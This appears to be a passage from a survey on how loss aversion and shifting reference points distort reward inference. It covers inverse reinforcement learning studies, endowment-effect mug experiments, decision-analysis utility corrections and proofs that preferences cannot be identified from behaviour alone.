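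The last row of the table suggests that some of the harm in their experiment may come from the learner's overconfidence. A learner that assumes a lot of noise learns little from the driver's trips, so the trips can't mislead it much. A β of 10 may have made the learner treat each biased choice as strong evidence. It is hard to tell how strong, because β is meaningful only relative to the size of the rewards, and Chan and colleagues do not state the four values each reward could take.

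### Did the simulated people face any losses?

The missing reward values matter even more for loss aversion, which affects a step-by-step planner only if the rewards include both gains and losses. If they include no losses, Prospect Bias tests only the effect of the logarithm. Without the values, we can't conclude from the random environments that loss aversion makes a person's behaviour less informative.

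*How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), a comparison of models of risky choice, makes the same point about real data. Its data set contains only gains, so lambda doesn't affect how well the model fits people whose reference point is the status quo. The comparison therefore counts three fitted parameters for them instead of four.

Chan and colleagues' other test environment did contain a loss. It is a five-by-five grid of ice where a person tries to reach one of two reward cells, each worth between 0 and 4, without falling into a hole worth −10. The person slips sideways on 20 percent of moves. Chan and colleagues describe the results as surprisingly similar to those from the random environments.

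Even there, c is an imperfect measure of loss aversion. The hole is actually 2.5 times as bad as a reward of 4 is good. With c at 1, the logarithm shrinks the hole to 2.40 and the reward to 1.61, so the hole feels only 1.5 times as bad. Relative to that reward, the person fears the hole more than a rational planner does only if c is above about 1.7. For a reward of 1, the threshold is about 2.9. A person with c at 2 is therefore too cautious when the reward is 4 and too bold when it is 1.

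Another simulation, *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020), reported a large gap between a standard learner and one that modelled prospect theory, but loss aversion didn't cause it. Two simulated people try to leave a room through different doors without colliding. They follow cumulative prospect theory, but every reward is at least 1, so the loss-aversion parameter lambda never applies. The rewards inferred by the learner that modelled prospect theory had an average correlation of 0.879 with the true ones, compared with 0.538 for the standard risk-neutral learner. The simulated people distorted probabilities and had diminishing sensitivity to rewards. They also reasoned only one or two steps about what the other person would do. The standard learner ignored this too, so the gap can't be attributed to prospect theory alone.

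### Copying the behaviour without the motives

Ikiz's (2023) bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Risk and Uncertainty Related Cognitive Biases*, did include losses. Ikiz simulated an expert who moves around a small grid that contains both rewards and punishments. The expert compromises between fast, intuitive thinking and slower thinking. The fast kind evaluates rewards and probabilities according to prospect theory, with loss aversion, while the slower kind uses the exact rewards. Choices further from the intuitive one require more mental effort.

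The learner used maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method closely related to Boltzmann choice. It starts with an arbitrary reward for each state and computes how often an agent with those rewards would visit each state. It then compares these frequencies with those in 200 sample paths from the expert, adjusts the rewards to reduce the difference, and repeats until the frequencies match.

The learner followed paths similar to the expert's but could not recover the expert's motives or how they interacted. This is expected, because the method stops adjusting once the learner's visits match the expert's, and it fits a single reward function to an expert who has two. The result also agrees with the earlier finding that a loss-averse planner behaves exactly like an optimal planner with a different reward.

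The thesis isn't strong evidence about loss aversion in particular. Ikiz's poster on the project, *Effect of Risk Related Cognitive Biases in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports that the largest gap between the expert and the learner came from the cost of mental effort. Ikiz used no human data and lists the simple environments and expert model as limitations.

### A robot among pedestrians

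The pedestrian simulation by Tung and colleagues compares an expected-utility learner with a CPT learner most directly. A robot moves through corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces where simulated pedestrians walk. At each point, it can take one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Because pedestrians react unpredictably, Tung and colleagues simulated each action 50 times and recorded five features of each result. The true reward is a weighted sum of these features:

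reward = 0.10 × clearance − 0.20 × disturbance to pedestrians + 0.30 × progress + 0.05 × smoothness − 0.25 × collisions

Tung and colleagues simulated three users, or teachers, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. One teacher chose by expected utility. The other two chose by cumulative prospect theory (CPT), one with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters and one with stronger biases.

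The learner whose model matched the teacher's had the lower regret. Tung and colleagues attribute the CPT learner's higher regret with the expected-utility teacher to its extra parameters, which it had to estimate from the same data. Adding loss aversion to a learner therefore increases its regret when the users aren't loss-averse.

Both CPT teachers combine loss aversion with probability weighting, and for rare events the weighting has the larger effect. A collision in one of the 50 simulated runs has a true probability of 2 percent, but the study's weighting formula, with the 1992 parameter for losses, raises this to about 7.7 percent, nearly four times as much. A lambda of 2.25 slightly more than doubles the weight of the loss. For the stronger teacher, the weighting multiplies the collision by about seven and lambda multiplies it by three. An experiment with a loss-averse teacher who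 judges probabilities correctly would show how much of the gap is due to lambda, but Tung and colleagues did not run one.

Loss aversion may not apply to some of the collisions. The teacher's formula compares an outcome's total reward with a reference point, whose value Tung and colleagues do not report. If the reference point is zero, a run with only one unit of progress and one collision scores 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, which counts as a gain, so lambda has no effect on it. If the reference point is 0.10, the same run is a loss and lambda applies.

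They also don't describe any change in the reference point during the experiment. With a fixed reference point, an expected-utility learner could reproduce loss aversion exactly if its utility function could bend at that point. Their expected-utility learner has only five weights and cannot represent a bend. Its high regret therefore shows that an inflexible learner performs badly with CPT users, and a more flexible one might perform better. The experiment did not include the harder case, in which the same outcome is a gain in one choice and a loss in another.

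### What counts as an error

Depending on how Tung and colleagues measure the value of an action, a learner could get low regret by copying its teacher's bias. Regret is normally zero or above, but with a biased teacher this is guaranteed only if the scoring uses the teacher's own biased values. If it used the average true reward, a learner that chose better than its teacher would have negative regret.

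In the loss frame, a person with a lambda of 2 values the coin toss at −25 and refuses it, although it is worth 25 dollars on average.

| Robot | Decision | Regret by the person's felt values | Regret in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the person's choice | refuses | 0 | 25 |
| Maximises dollars | accepts | 25 | 0 |

If Tung and colleagues calculated regret from felt values, the CPT learner's low regret shows that it predicted what the teacher would choose. It doesn't show that the learner recovered the five weights in the true reward, which a robot would need if its designers wanted it to leave out the teacher's bias. Comparing the inferred weights with the true ones would test this, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

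### Bounds on the reward error

Skalse and Abate showed that a small error in the choice model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a similar result, but also showed that under certain assumptions the reward error grows at most linearly with the error in the human model.

Hong and colleagues measure the mistake in the choice model by KL divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the right probabilities and grows as the predictions get worse. In any environment with continuous actions, they can construct a person who is as close as one likes to the assumed model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data,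 a pattern they consider unlikely in practice.

The encouraging result limits the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

Here c measures how sharply the probability of an action changes with the reward, and is not the loss-aversion parameter. The bound requires the choice probabilities to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla.

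A loss-averse person can break this condition at the reference point. Suppose someone with a lambda of 2 and a β of 1 can accept or refuse an item whose true worth to them is −0.1, 0 or 0.1. They refuse it with probabilities of 55.0, 50.0 and 47.5 percent. Log-concavity requires the middle probability to be at least the geometric mean of the other two, which is 51.1 percent, so the condition fails. With a lambda of 1, the probabilities would be 52.5, 50.0 and 47.5 percent, and the condition would hold at this point because the geometric mean would be 49.9 percent. Hong and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't cover loss aversion like this, but the errors aren't necessarily large, since Hong and colleagues suspect that weaker conditions would also give a bound.

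Even if the bound did apply, it would be loose for a strongly loss-averse person. In the loss frame of the coin toss, with a β of 0.1 and a learner that correctly assumes a reward gap of 25, the KL divergence is about 0.18 for a person with a lambda of 1.31 and about 2.1 for a person with a lambda of 2. For the same c, the bound on the error is therefore more than 11 times as high for the second person.

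Hong and colleagues' experiments were also encouraging, but none tested loss aversion. They simulated people with wrong beliefs about how the environment works, short-sighted people and people still learning a task. In these simulations, reward errors grew no faster than the errors in the choice model. The researchers also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's location steadily improved as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic.

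### Treating the bias as noise

Designers who don't know which bias a person has can still estimate how noisy the person's choices seem. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested how much this helps in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their simulated people moved around grids where each cell's colour determined its reward. One learner assumed a β of 1, another fitted β in a calibration phase, and a third knew the person's exact bias. They scored all three by the true reward, so a learner gained nothing by copying a bias that led to worse outcomes.

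The simulations covered short-sightedness, optimism or pessimism, and a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment, but not loss aversion. Fitting β reduced regret for short-sightedness and for the focus on intense moments, but not for optimism. The learner that knew the bias often did much better than the one that fitted β. In a study with seven people, fitting β helped when they gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls. It made little difference when they compared two options, which they did almost perfectly.

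Ghosal and colleagues also explain why it is safer to assume too much noise than too little. The probability that the learner gives to a person's mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the learner becomes confident in some other reward that makes the mistake look sensible.

Their analysis of short-sightedness and optimism suggests that fitting β would often fail for loss-averse people. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting β stayed nearly the same whatever the true reward was, so a value fitted on one task was still useful on another. For optimistic people, it varied much more, as it would for loss-averse people. Someone with a lambda of 2 and a true β of 0.1 appears to have a β of 0.1 when choosing between sure gains, 0.2 when choosing between sure losses, and 0 when refusing the coin toss in the loss frame. A robot that calibrated β on sure losses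 would be too confident in what it inferred from every other choice.

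## Has the problem been seen with real people?

In experiments, the value people put on a thing changes with their reference point, and this change misleads a learner that assumes people maximize expected utility. The experiments show much less about how wrong the learned reward becomes, because most of them recorded prices or choices without inferring a reward and testing it in another setting.

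### One mug, three prices

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to a random half of the students in a class and let them trade with the other half. Because the split was random, owners and non-owners should have liked the mugs equally on average. If owning a mug doesn't change how much someone values it, about half of the mugs should change hands, because about half of the people who like the mugs most will start without one.

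The first experiment had 44 students at Cornell University, with 11 trades predicted in each round. They first traded tokens that they could exchange for a stated sum of cash, and made as many trades as predicted. When they traded mugs, they made only about a fifth of the predicted trades, and the median owner asked for more than twice what the median buyer would pay. The students traded mugs for four rounds, any of which could be the one that counted, and the gap did not close. Across the first four experiments, the students made 91 percent of the predicted trades with tokens and 31 percent with mugs, pens and other goods.

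The trading rules were the same for tokens, so if the students had found trading troublesome or misunderstood the form, they should have traded too few tokens as well.

Buyers also differ from sellers in having to spend their own money, so Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler added a third group, the choosers, to two later experiments. At each of a series of prices, a chooser picked either a mug or that amount of cash. Sellers and choosers face the same final outcomes, because each goes home with either a mug or the money. The table shows the median value each group put on a mug.

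| Group | What they decide at each price | 77 students at Simon Fraser University | 117 students at the University of British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Keep their mug or sell it | $7.12 | $7.00 |
| Choosers | Receive a mug or receive the money | $3.12 | $3.50 |
| Buyers | Pay for a mug or keep their money | $2.87 | $2.00 |

At a price of 5 dollars, the typical seller keeps the mug and the typical chooser takes the cash. An expected-utility learner would infer from the sellers that a mug is worth more than 5 dollars and from the choosers that it is worth less. The coin toss in two frames leads to the same kind of contradiction, but this example involves real goods and no risk.

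The gaps also give a rough estimate of loss aversion. If value is a straight line on each side of the reference point, a chooser reports the undistorted value. As with the value of time, a seller's price is that value multiplied by the lambda for mugs, and a buyer's offer is that value divided by the lambda for money. The Simon Fraser medians imply a lambda of 2.3 for mugs and only 1.1 for money, and the British Columbia medians imply 2.0 and 1.75. These ratios are imprecise because the groups were small and contained different people, but in both experiments the estimated loss aversion was greater for mugs than for money. This resembles the Danish drivers who were more loss-averse about time than about money.

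### Is the gap only confusion?

In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap* (2005), Plott and Zeiler argued that people may state prices that differ from their true values because they misunderstand how the experiment works. Many of these experiments use a random-price rule. A seller states the lowest price they would accept, the experimenter draws a price at random, and the seller sells at the drawn price if it is at least as high as the stated one. Sellers do best under this rule by stating their true value, since someone who values a mug at 4 dollars but states 6 will miss a sale at 5. But anyone who treats the question as the start of a negotiation will ask too much as a seller and offer too little as a buyer, which produces a gap between selling and buying prices without any loss aversion.

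Earlier experimenters had guarded against such mistakes with anonymity, practice, training or a rule that rewards honesty. Plott and Zeiler used all of these together and trained people extensively in the pricing rule before asking them to price mugs. The gap between buying and selling prices disappeared, and they concluded that such gaps are not good evidence for loss aversion.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had anticipated part of this objection. In one experiment, they told 59 students that the price would be random and that their answers couldn't affect it, and still found a median selling price of $5.75 and a median buying price of $2.25. In another, which used no price form, they paired 70 students and gave one member of each pair a chocolate bar. When the pairs bargained over a ticket worth $3 to one and $5 to the other, 29 of the 35 pairs agreed on a sale. Only 7 agreed on a sale of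 the chocolate, although 17.5 sales would be expected if owning the bar made no difference. Misunderstanding a pricing rule can't explain the chocolate result, and a habit of hard bargaining should have prevented the ticket sales too.

Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated Plott and Zeiler's procedure and also found no gap for mugs, but they found a persistent one for lotteries. They pointed out that Plott and Zeiler's own unpublished lottery data contained the same gap. In *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2010) agreed that the lottery data contained gaps and that two sentences in their 2005 abstract could mislead. They explained that the 14 lottery rounds were paid practice for the mug round, with no training beforehand, and that many of the answers made no sense on any theory of preferences. They also argued that sellers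 and buyers seemed to hold different beliefs about the same lottery's chances, so the two groups weren't pricing the same thing. Plott and Zeiler's original claim was about mugs and similar goods, where they could make the gap appear or disappear by changing the procedure.

Four years later, the mug result itself failed to replicate. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, used the training and practice rounds and still found that sellers valued a mug more than buyers did. The gap remained even among people who never made a dominated choice in the practice lotteries, meaning one that leaves a person worse off whatever their tastes. These people seem to have understood the rules.

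Confusion therefore probably adds to the gap in some experiments but is unlikely to explain all of it. Plott and Zeiler's result and its replication by Isoni and colleagues show that the size of the gap depends on details that nobody has fully identified. The dispute matters less for reward learning than for psychology, because a learner infers too high a value from sellers' prices even if the sellers ask for too much out of confusion, and the people it observes outside a laboratory won't have had 14 rounds of practice. The cause does matter when a designer tries to correct the error, since better instructions would help with confusion, but accounting for loss aversion requires a different model of the person.

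### Two questions that should have the same answer

Decision analysts faced this problem long before engineers did. They help patients, companies and governments choose among risky options by measuring the client's utilities and calculating which option has the highest expected utility. This measurement is a simple form of reward inference. The analyst asks about easy gambles, assumes the client answers by expected utility, and infers the utilities from the answers.

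Two kinds of question are common. Set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and the utility of winning 100 dollars at 1. A certainty-equivalence question fixes the gamble and asks for the sure amount:

"What sure amount is exactly as good as a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars?"

Suppose the client answers 42 dollars. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the analyst records that 42 dollars has a utility of 0.5.

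A probability-equivalence question fixes the sure amount and asks for the chance:

"What chance of 100 dollars is exactly as good as 42 dollars for sure?"

If the client answers p, the analyst records that 42 dollars has a utility of p. Under expected utility, the client has to answer 50 percent, because both questions describe the same indifference between 42 dollars and an even chance of 100 dollars. They differ only in which number the client fills in.

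In 1985, John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker reported that people's answers to the two kinds of question were inconsistent. Prospect theory can explain this. In the certainty question, the client has nothing yet, so every outcome is a gain and lambda has no effect. In the probability question, the client is offered a sure 42 dollars and may treat it as the reference point. Winning the gamble is then a gain of 58 dollars, and losing it is a loss of 42.

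Take a client whose true utility is simply the number of dollars, so that 42 dollars has a utility of 0.42. The client is loss-averse with a lambda of 2.25 and distorts probabilities by the 1992 formula,

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. In the certainty question, the 50 percent chance feels like 42 percent, so the client asks for 42 dollars. In the probability question, the client is indifferent when the felt gain equals the felt loss:

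w(p) × 58 = 2.25 × w(1 − p) × 42

This happens when p is about 0.70, because 0.534 × 58 and 2.25 × 0.328 × 42 are both about 31. The analyst has now recorded the utility of the same 42 dollars as 0.50 and as 0.70, and both are too high. Loss aversion accounts for the whole difference between them, because a client with the same distorted probabilities but a lambda of 1 would have answered about 0.41 instead of 0.70.

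The error can change the advice. Suppose the client could give up a sure 42 dollars for a 60 percent chance of 100. An analyst who assigns the sure amount a utility of 0.70 would advise against the gamble, but its true utility is 0.42, so the client should take the gamble.

### Correcting the answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed that analysts use prospect theory to interpret a client's answers but still use expected utility to work out the best decision. The usual response would be to use expected utility for both and accept the resulting bias.

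The corrections come from solving the two indifference equations for the unknown utility U(x), where x is the sure amount. For a certainty question about a gamble with probability p of the top prize:

U(x) = w⁺(p)

For a probability question with the answer p:

U(x) = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)]

Here w⁺ is the weighting formula for gains and w⁻ the one for losses. The first correction contains no lambda because all the outcomes are gains. The client's answer of 70 percent to the probability question gives

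U(42) = 0.534 / (0.534 + 2.25 × 0.328) = 0.42

and the certainty question also gives w⁺(0.5) = 0.42. The two methods now agree with each other and with the client's true utility. The table shows what the formulas do to other answers, with the 1992 medians.

| Probability in the question or answer | Utility if the client follows expected utility | Corrected utility, certainty question | Corrected utility, probability question |
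|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The corrections can be large. An expected-utility analyst would record a probability answer of 50 percent as a utility of 0.50, but the corrected value is 0.29. For an answer of 10 percent, the effects of distorted probabilities and loss aversion almost cancel.

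Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the proposal in an experiment and report that the corrections removed the discrepancies between the two methods. This is the most direct human evidence that modelling the reference point can correct an inferred utility, and the corrections needed no new data from the participants. The researchers still consider the formulas second-best. Where possible, they would rather have the analyst correct the biases in conversation with the client, and they offer the corrected utilities for cases where that can't happen.

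But two methods can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a client again cares only about dollars and distorts probabilities as before, but has a lambda of 1.31, the average from Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's meta-analysis. This client names 42 dollars in the certainty question and a 51 percent chance in the probability question. The uncorrected utilities are 0.50 and 0.51, so the analyst sees no problem, although the true utility is 0.42.

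When this client's answers are corrected with a lambda of 2.25, the certainty answer comes out right, at 0.42, but the probability answer falls to 0.30, which is farther from the truth than the uncorrected 0.51. A single set of parameters may therefore remove the discrepancy for a group as a whole but create one for some of its members. The clients most at risk are the gain-seeking people whom Campos-Mercade and colleagues identified, since the formula adjusts their answers for a bias they don't have.

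The correction also assumes that the client takes the sure amount as the reference point in only one of the two questions. Mellers and Yin make the same assumption about choices between a sure option and a gamble. If a client took current wealth as the reference point both times, lambda would drop out of both formulas, and the correction would make the utility from the probability question too low.

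### Values learned in one setting and used in another

Clients in a utility interview know what each option pays, but people often have to learn this by trial and error. The reference point can then affect the values they remember.

Consider four slot machines. Machines A and B pay 10 cents, A on 75 percent of plays and B on 25 percent. Machines C and D pay 1 dollar, C on 75 percent of plays and D on 25 percent. A player learns about A and B together and about C and D together. The averages are 7.5 and 2.5 cents for A and B, and 75 and 25 cents for C and D. Suppose the player remembers how much better or worse each machine did than the average of its pair:

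| Machine | Average payment | Average of its pair | Remembered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 cents | 5 cents | +2.5 |
| B | 2.5 cents | 5 cents | −2.5 |
| C | 75 cents | 50 cents | +25 |
| D | 25 cents | 50 cents | −25 |

The remembered values work well for the player as long as the pairs stay the same, since A beats B and C beats D. If the casino then offers A against D, the player picks A, although D pays more than three times as much. An expected-utility learner would infer from that choice that the player gets more reward from A.

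Sophie Bavard, Stefano Palminteri and their co-workers found this kind of mistake in experiments published in 2018. People learned by trial and error which option to choose in each of several pairs. The pairs differed in whether people could win or lose money and in how much was at stake. The model that best fitted their choices measured each outcome from a reference point set by the pair and rescaled it to the range of outcomes in that pair. When the researchers took options out of their original pairs, people made choices that looked irrational. Choices depended more on context when people saw more information about the outcomes.

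The slot-machine example requires only a moving reference point, not loss aversion. The player's remembered values also don't transfer to the choice between A and D, so a machine that used them to make that choice would lose money for the player even if an engineer had inferred them perfectly.

### Robots that expect people to be cautious

The studies closest to reward inference come from robotics, because a robot has to predict what a human partner will do. Kwon and colleagues compared the standard Boltzmann model of the partner, which they call noisily rational, with their prospect-theory version, which they call risk-aware.

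Their driving study asked 30 people recruited online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow traffic light. Running a red light would cost 500 dollars, while stopping would make them late and also bring a fine. The chance of the light turning red was 95 percent in some questions and 5 percent in others. Everyone answered some questions that gave the chance as a number, some that gave a record of earlier cars, such as a light that had turned red for 19 of the last 380, and some that gave no figure. Half of the questions had an 8-second time limit.

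Most people stopped in every version. Stopping has the higher expected reward when the light has a 95 percent chance of turning red, but accelerating does when the chance is 5 percent. Kwon and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of the KL divergence between its predictions and people's choices, where lower is better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. The two models did equally well except on the 5 percent questions. When the expected rewards were far apart, people chose the better action in 93 percent of trials, so the bias showed up mainly in close decisions.

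In a second study, a person and a robot arm stack cups into one of two towers. The stable tower earns 20 points and never falls. The unstable one earns 105 points but collapses 80 percent of the time, so it earns 21 on average. Most of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable tower. The risk-aware model fit their choices better, scoring −8.7 against −1.3 for the noisily rational model (lower is better). The noisily rational model can't predict that more than half of people will choose the stable tower, because that tower earns less on average.

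Then 10 people stacked cups with the robot in the laboratory. They built the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. When the robot used the noisily rational model, it predicted the unstable tower and often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the risk-aware model, the pair finished faster and the robot arm travelled less far. People also rated that robot as more efficient, but their preference for working with it fell just short of statistical significance.

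The laboratory result shows that predicting people's choices better can improve a robot's behaviour. The online scores are weaker evidence for prospect theory, because Kwon and colleagues scored each model on the same distribution of choices they had fitted it to. With two options, that distribution is a single percentage, and a model with several adjustable parameters can match almost any percentage. In a follow-up simulation, the risk-aware model fitted reckless drivers as easily as cautious ones. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters could overfit when data are scarce.

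Neither task isolates loss aversion. Kwon and colleagues' formula applies lambda only to negative rewards, so lambda has no effect on the towers, which earn 105, 20 or 0 points. The 1992 parameters wrongly predict the unstable tower, because they raise a 20 percent chance to 26 percent, which gives that tower a value of 15.7 against 14.0 for the stable one. Loss aversion could explain the caution if people took the sure 20 points as their reference point. Then anyone with a lambda above about 1.06 would build the stable tower, even with undistorted probabilities. In the driving task, the only outcomes are a fine or no fine. If drivers take paying nothing as their reference point, lambda multiplies the value of both options and leaves their order unchanged. Overweighting the 5 percent chance is enough to explain why they stop, since the 1992 formula turns it into 11 percent.

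Most importantly, these studies tested how well a model predicted people's choices, and did not test whether an inferred reward was accurate. The robot was given the points and probabilities, so it only had to fit the parameters of the choice model. A robot that had to infer the reward could have explained the cautious stackers without any bias. If people dislike seeing a tower collapse by as little as 1.25 points' worth, the stable tower becomes the better choice. We can't tell from the points whether people felt that dislike, because Kwon and colleagues defined the best choice as the one that earns the most points.

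Tung and colleagues' 2026 pedestrian study estimated the reward together with the CPT parameters, but all of its users were simulated.

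## Can a learner separate what people value from their loss aversion?

A learner that allows for loss aversion has to estimate what the person values, how much extra weight they give to losses, and where their reference point lies, all from the same choices. It can't separate these from behaviour alone, but it can if it sees choices in more than one frame and knows the reference point in each.

### Behaviour alone is not enough

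Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases, and an observer sees only the behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward.

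Take the person who accepts the coin toss in the gain frame and refuses it in the loss frame. At least five pairs explain both choices:

| What the person wants | How they choose | What a machine serving those wants would do in the loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Double every loss, then take the best option | Accept the toss |
| Dollars, and not to lose money they already have | Take the best option | Refuse |
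| Nothing | Follow fixed habits | Either |
| To accept in the gain frame and refuse in the loss frame | Take the best option | Refuse |
| As few dollars as possible | Pursue the opposite of what they want, doubling every loss | Refuse |

More observation doesn't resolve the ambiguity, which remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does, there is some reward function consistent with its observations under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

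Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when there are too many, doesn't show which steps in a person's choice are wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For the person with the coin toss, a short program counts the dollars, doubles the losses and chooses the option with the larger total. The first row of the table treats the counting as a want and the doubling as a bias, but the same program could be all habit, with no wants behind it, or all want, with no bias. Relabelling the steps adds almost nothing to the program's length. Neither does reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner, so this preference can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite either.

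Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is longer than these odd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, they cite anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and which seems to affect chocolate more than wine. This claim about length is a conjecture with informal support. The rest of their argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design one that gives the right answer the shortest code, though they argue that no reasonable language would.

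People still judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and rationality that do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions. A learner needs some too. Assuming that people want more money and usually act sensibly to get it would rule out the last three rows. It would not distinguish between the first two, which are both plausible but lead the machine to opposite actions.

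### Three choices that reveal lambda

A learner can recover the utilities, β and lambda from three questions if it knows the reference point in each question and assumes that the extra weight on losses is a bias, that the person doesn't distort probabilities, and that β stays the same throughout.

The possible outcomes are w, w + 100 and w + 250 dollars, with utilities of 0, a and 1. Fixing the lowest and highest utilities at 0 and 1 only sets the scale. The learner doesn't assume that each dollar adds the same utility, so it has to infer a. Lambda multiplies losses measured in utility, not in dollars.

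| Question | Reference point | Log-odds of accepting | What the learner works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40% chance of w + 250, otherwise w, or a sure w + 100 (gain frame) | w | 0 | β × (0.4 − a) = 0, so a = 0.4 |
| The same with a 50% chance (gain frame) | w | 2.5 | β × (0.5 − 0.4) = 2.5, so β = 25 |
| The same with a 50% chance (loss frame) | w + 100 | −2.5 | 25 × (0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × lambda × 0.4) = −2.5, so lambda = 2 |

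The person accepts 50, 92 and 8 percent of the time across the three questions. The two gain-frame questions contain no losses, so lambda can't affect the answers, and the utility and the noise can be estimated from them without knowing lambda. Lambda is then the only unknown in the loss-frame question. Bleichrodt and colleagues' correction also relied on knowing which outcomes were losses, but it took lambda from published medians.

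The estimates need a lot of data. With 100 answers to each question, the 95 percent confidence interval for lambda runs from about 1.7 to 2.3. Few people would answer the same question 100 times without remembering their earlier answers. Pooling answers from many people avoids this, but their lambdas differ.

The example also depends on gambles where the person is nearly indifferent. In principle, choices over sure amounts would be enough, because a loss-averse person avoids losing 100 dollars more reliably than they choose to gain 100. But with these numbers they would choose the gain 99.995 percent of the time, so the learner would almost never see the mistakes that reveal this difference.

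Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a related result about yes-or-no decisions. Their running example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. A doctor who minimises expected cost treats whenever the probability of a heart attack exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad the doctor considers each kind of mistake. An observer can locate this threshold precisely if many cases fall near it, but any threshold fits the doctor's decisions if every case is clear-cut.

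Uncertainty makes the felt costs easier to learn, but it doesn't remove loss aversion from them. Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad, but the doctor sees harm from an unnecessary treatment as a loss and harm from a missed heart attack as a forgone gain. With a lambda of 2, the doctor treats only when the probability of a heart attack is above two thirds, and the observer concludes that unnecessary treatment is twice as bad. Laidlaw and Russell show that the true costs are recoverable from some suboptimal doctors, such as those who ignore part of the patient's information. But their result depends on assumptions about which decision rules the doctor considers, and those assumptions don't cover a doctor who weighs the mistakes wrongly.

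Probability weighting barely changes the lambda inferred in the three-question example, but it nearly doubles the β. If the person distorts probabilities by the 1992 formulas, the same three answers imply an a of 0.37, a β of about 49 and a lambda of 1.88. A fourth gain-frame question hardly helps to decide whether the person distorts probabilities. With a 30 percent chance of the prize, the two accounts predict that the person accepts 7.6 and 7.2 percent of the time.

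### When the reference point is wrong or unknown

A learner that assumes the same reference point in both frames can't recover lambda. If it assumes w, no outcome counts as a loss, so lambda doesn't appear in its formulas. If it assumes w + 100, lambda does appear, but the opposite answers from the two frames cancel out. When the frames are equally common, the best fit is a β of zero, and then every lambda fits equally well.

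Collecting answers in the loss frame alone doesn't help either, even if the learner has the right reference point. For a gamble with a chance p of the prize, the person's log-odds are

15 × p − 20 × (1 − p)

where 15 is β × (1 − a) and 20 is β × lambda × a. The learner can measure these two numbers, but it has three unknowns, so very different people give identical answers:

| Lambda | Utility of w + 100 | β |
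|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 20 |

A restriction on the reward can substitute for a second frame. If the learner assumes that utility is linear in dollars, w + 100 must have a utility of 0.4, so lambda must be 2. Tung and colleagues' CPT learner can in principle separate reward from loss aversion in a similar way, because its reward is a fixed weighted sum of five features, and any bend at the reference point has to come from lambda. The risk is that the bend reflects what the person values. Someone who needs 100 dollars for rent tomorrow may have a lambda of 1 and still lose a great deal of utility below w + 100, as in the first row.

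The learner may also know that the reference point moved without knowing how far. Let r be the utility of the reference point, somewhere between 0 and a. The loss-frame log-odds become

β × [(p − a) − (1 − p) × r × (lambda − 1)]

In the three-question example, this gives a lambda of 2 if the person is used to having all of the extra 100 dollars (r = 0.4). If they are used to only 50 of it (r = 0.2), the same answers give a lambda of 3, and if only 25 (r = 0.1), a lambda of 5. Changing the chance p doesn't separate r from lambda, because they enter the formula only through the product r × (lambda − 1).

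A fourth outcome can distinguish between the possible reference points. Suppose the gamble now pays either w + 250 or w + 50 at even odds, and w + 50 has a utility of 0.2. A person who has adapted to all 100 dollars sees w + 50 as a loss and accepts the gamble 92 percent of the time. A person who has adapted to only 50 dollars sees no loss and accepts 99 percent of the time. Locating a reference point therefore requires outcomes on both sides of each of its possible values.

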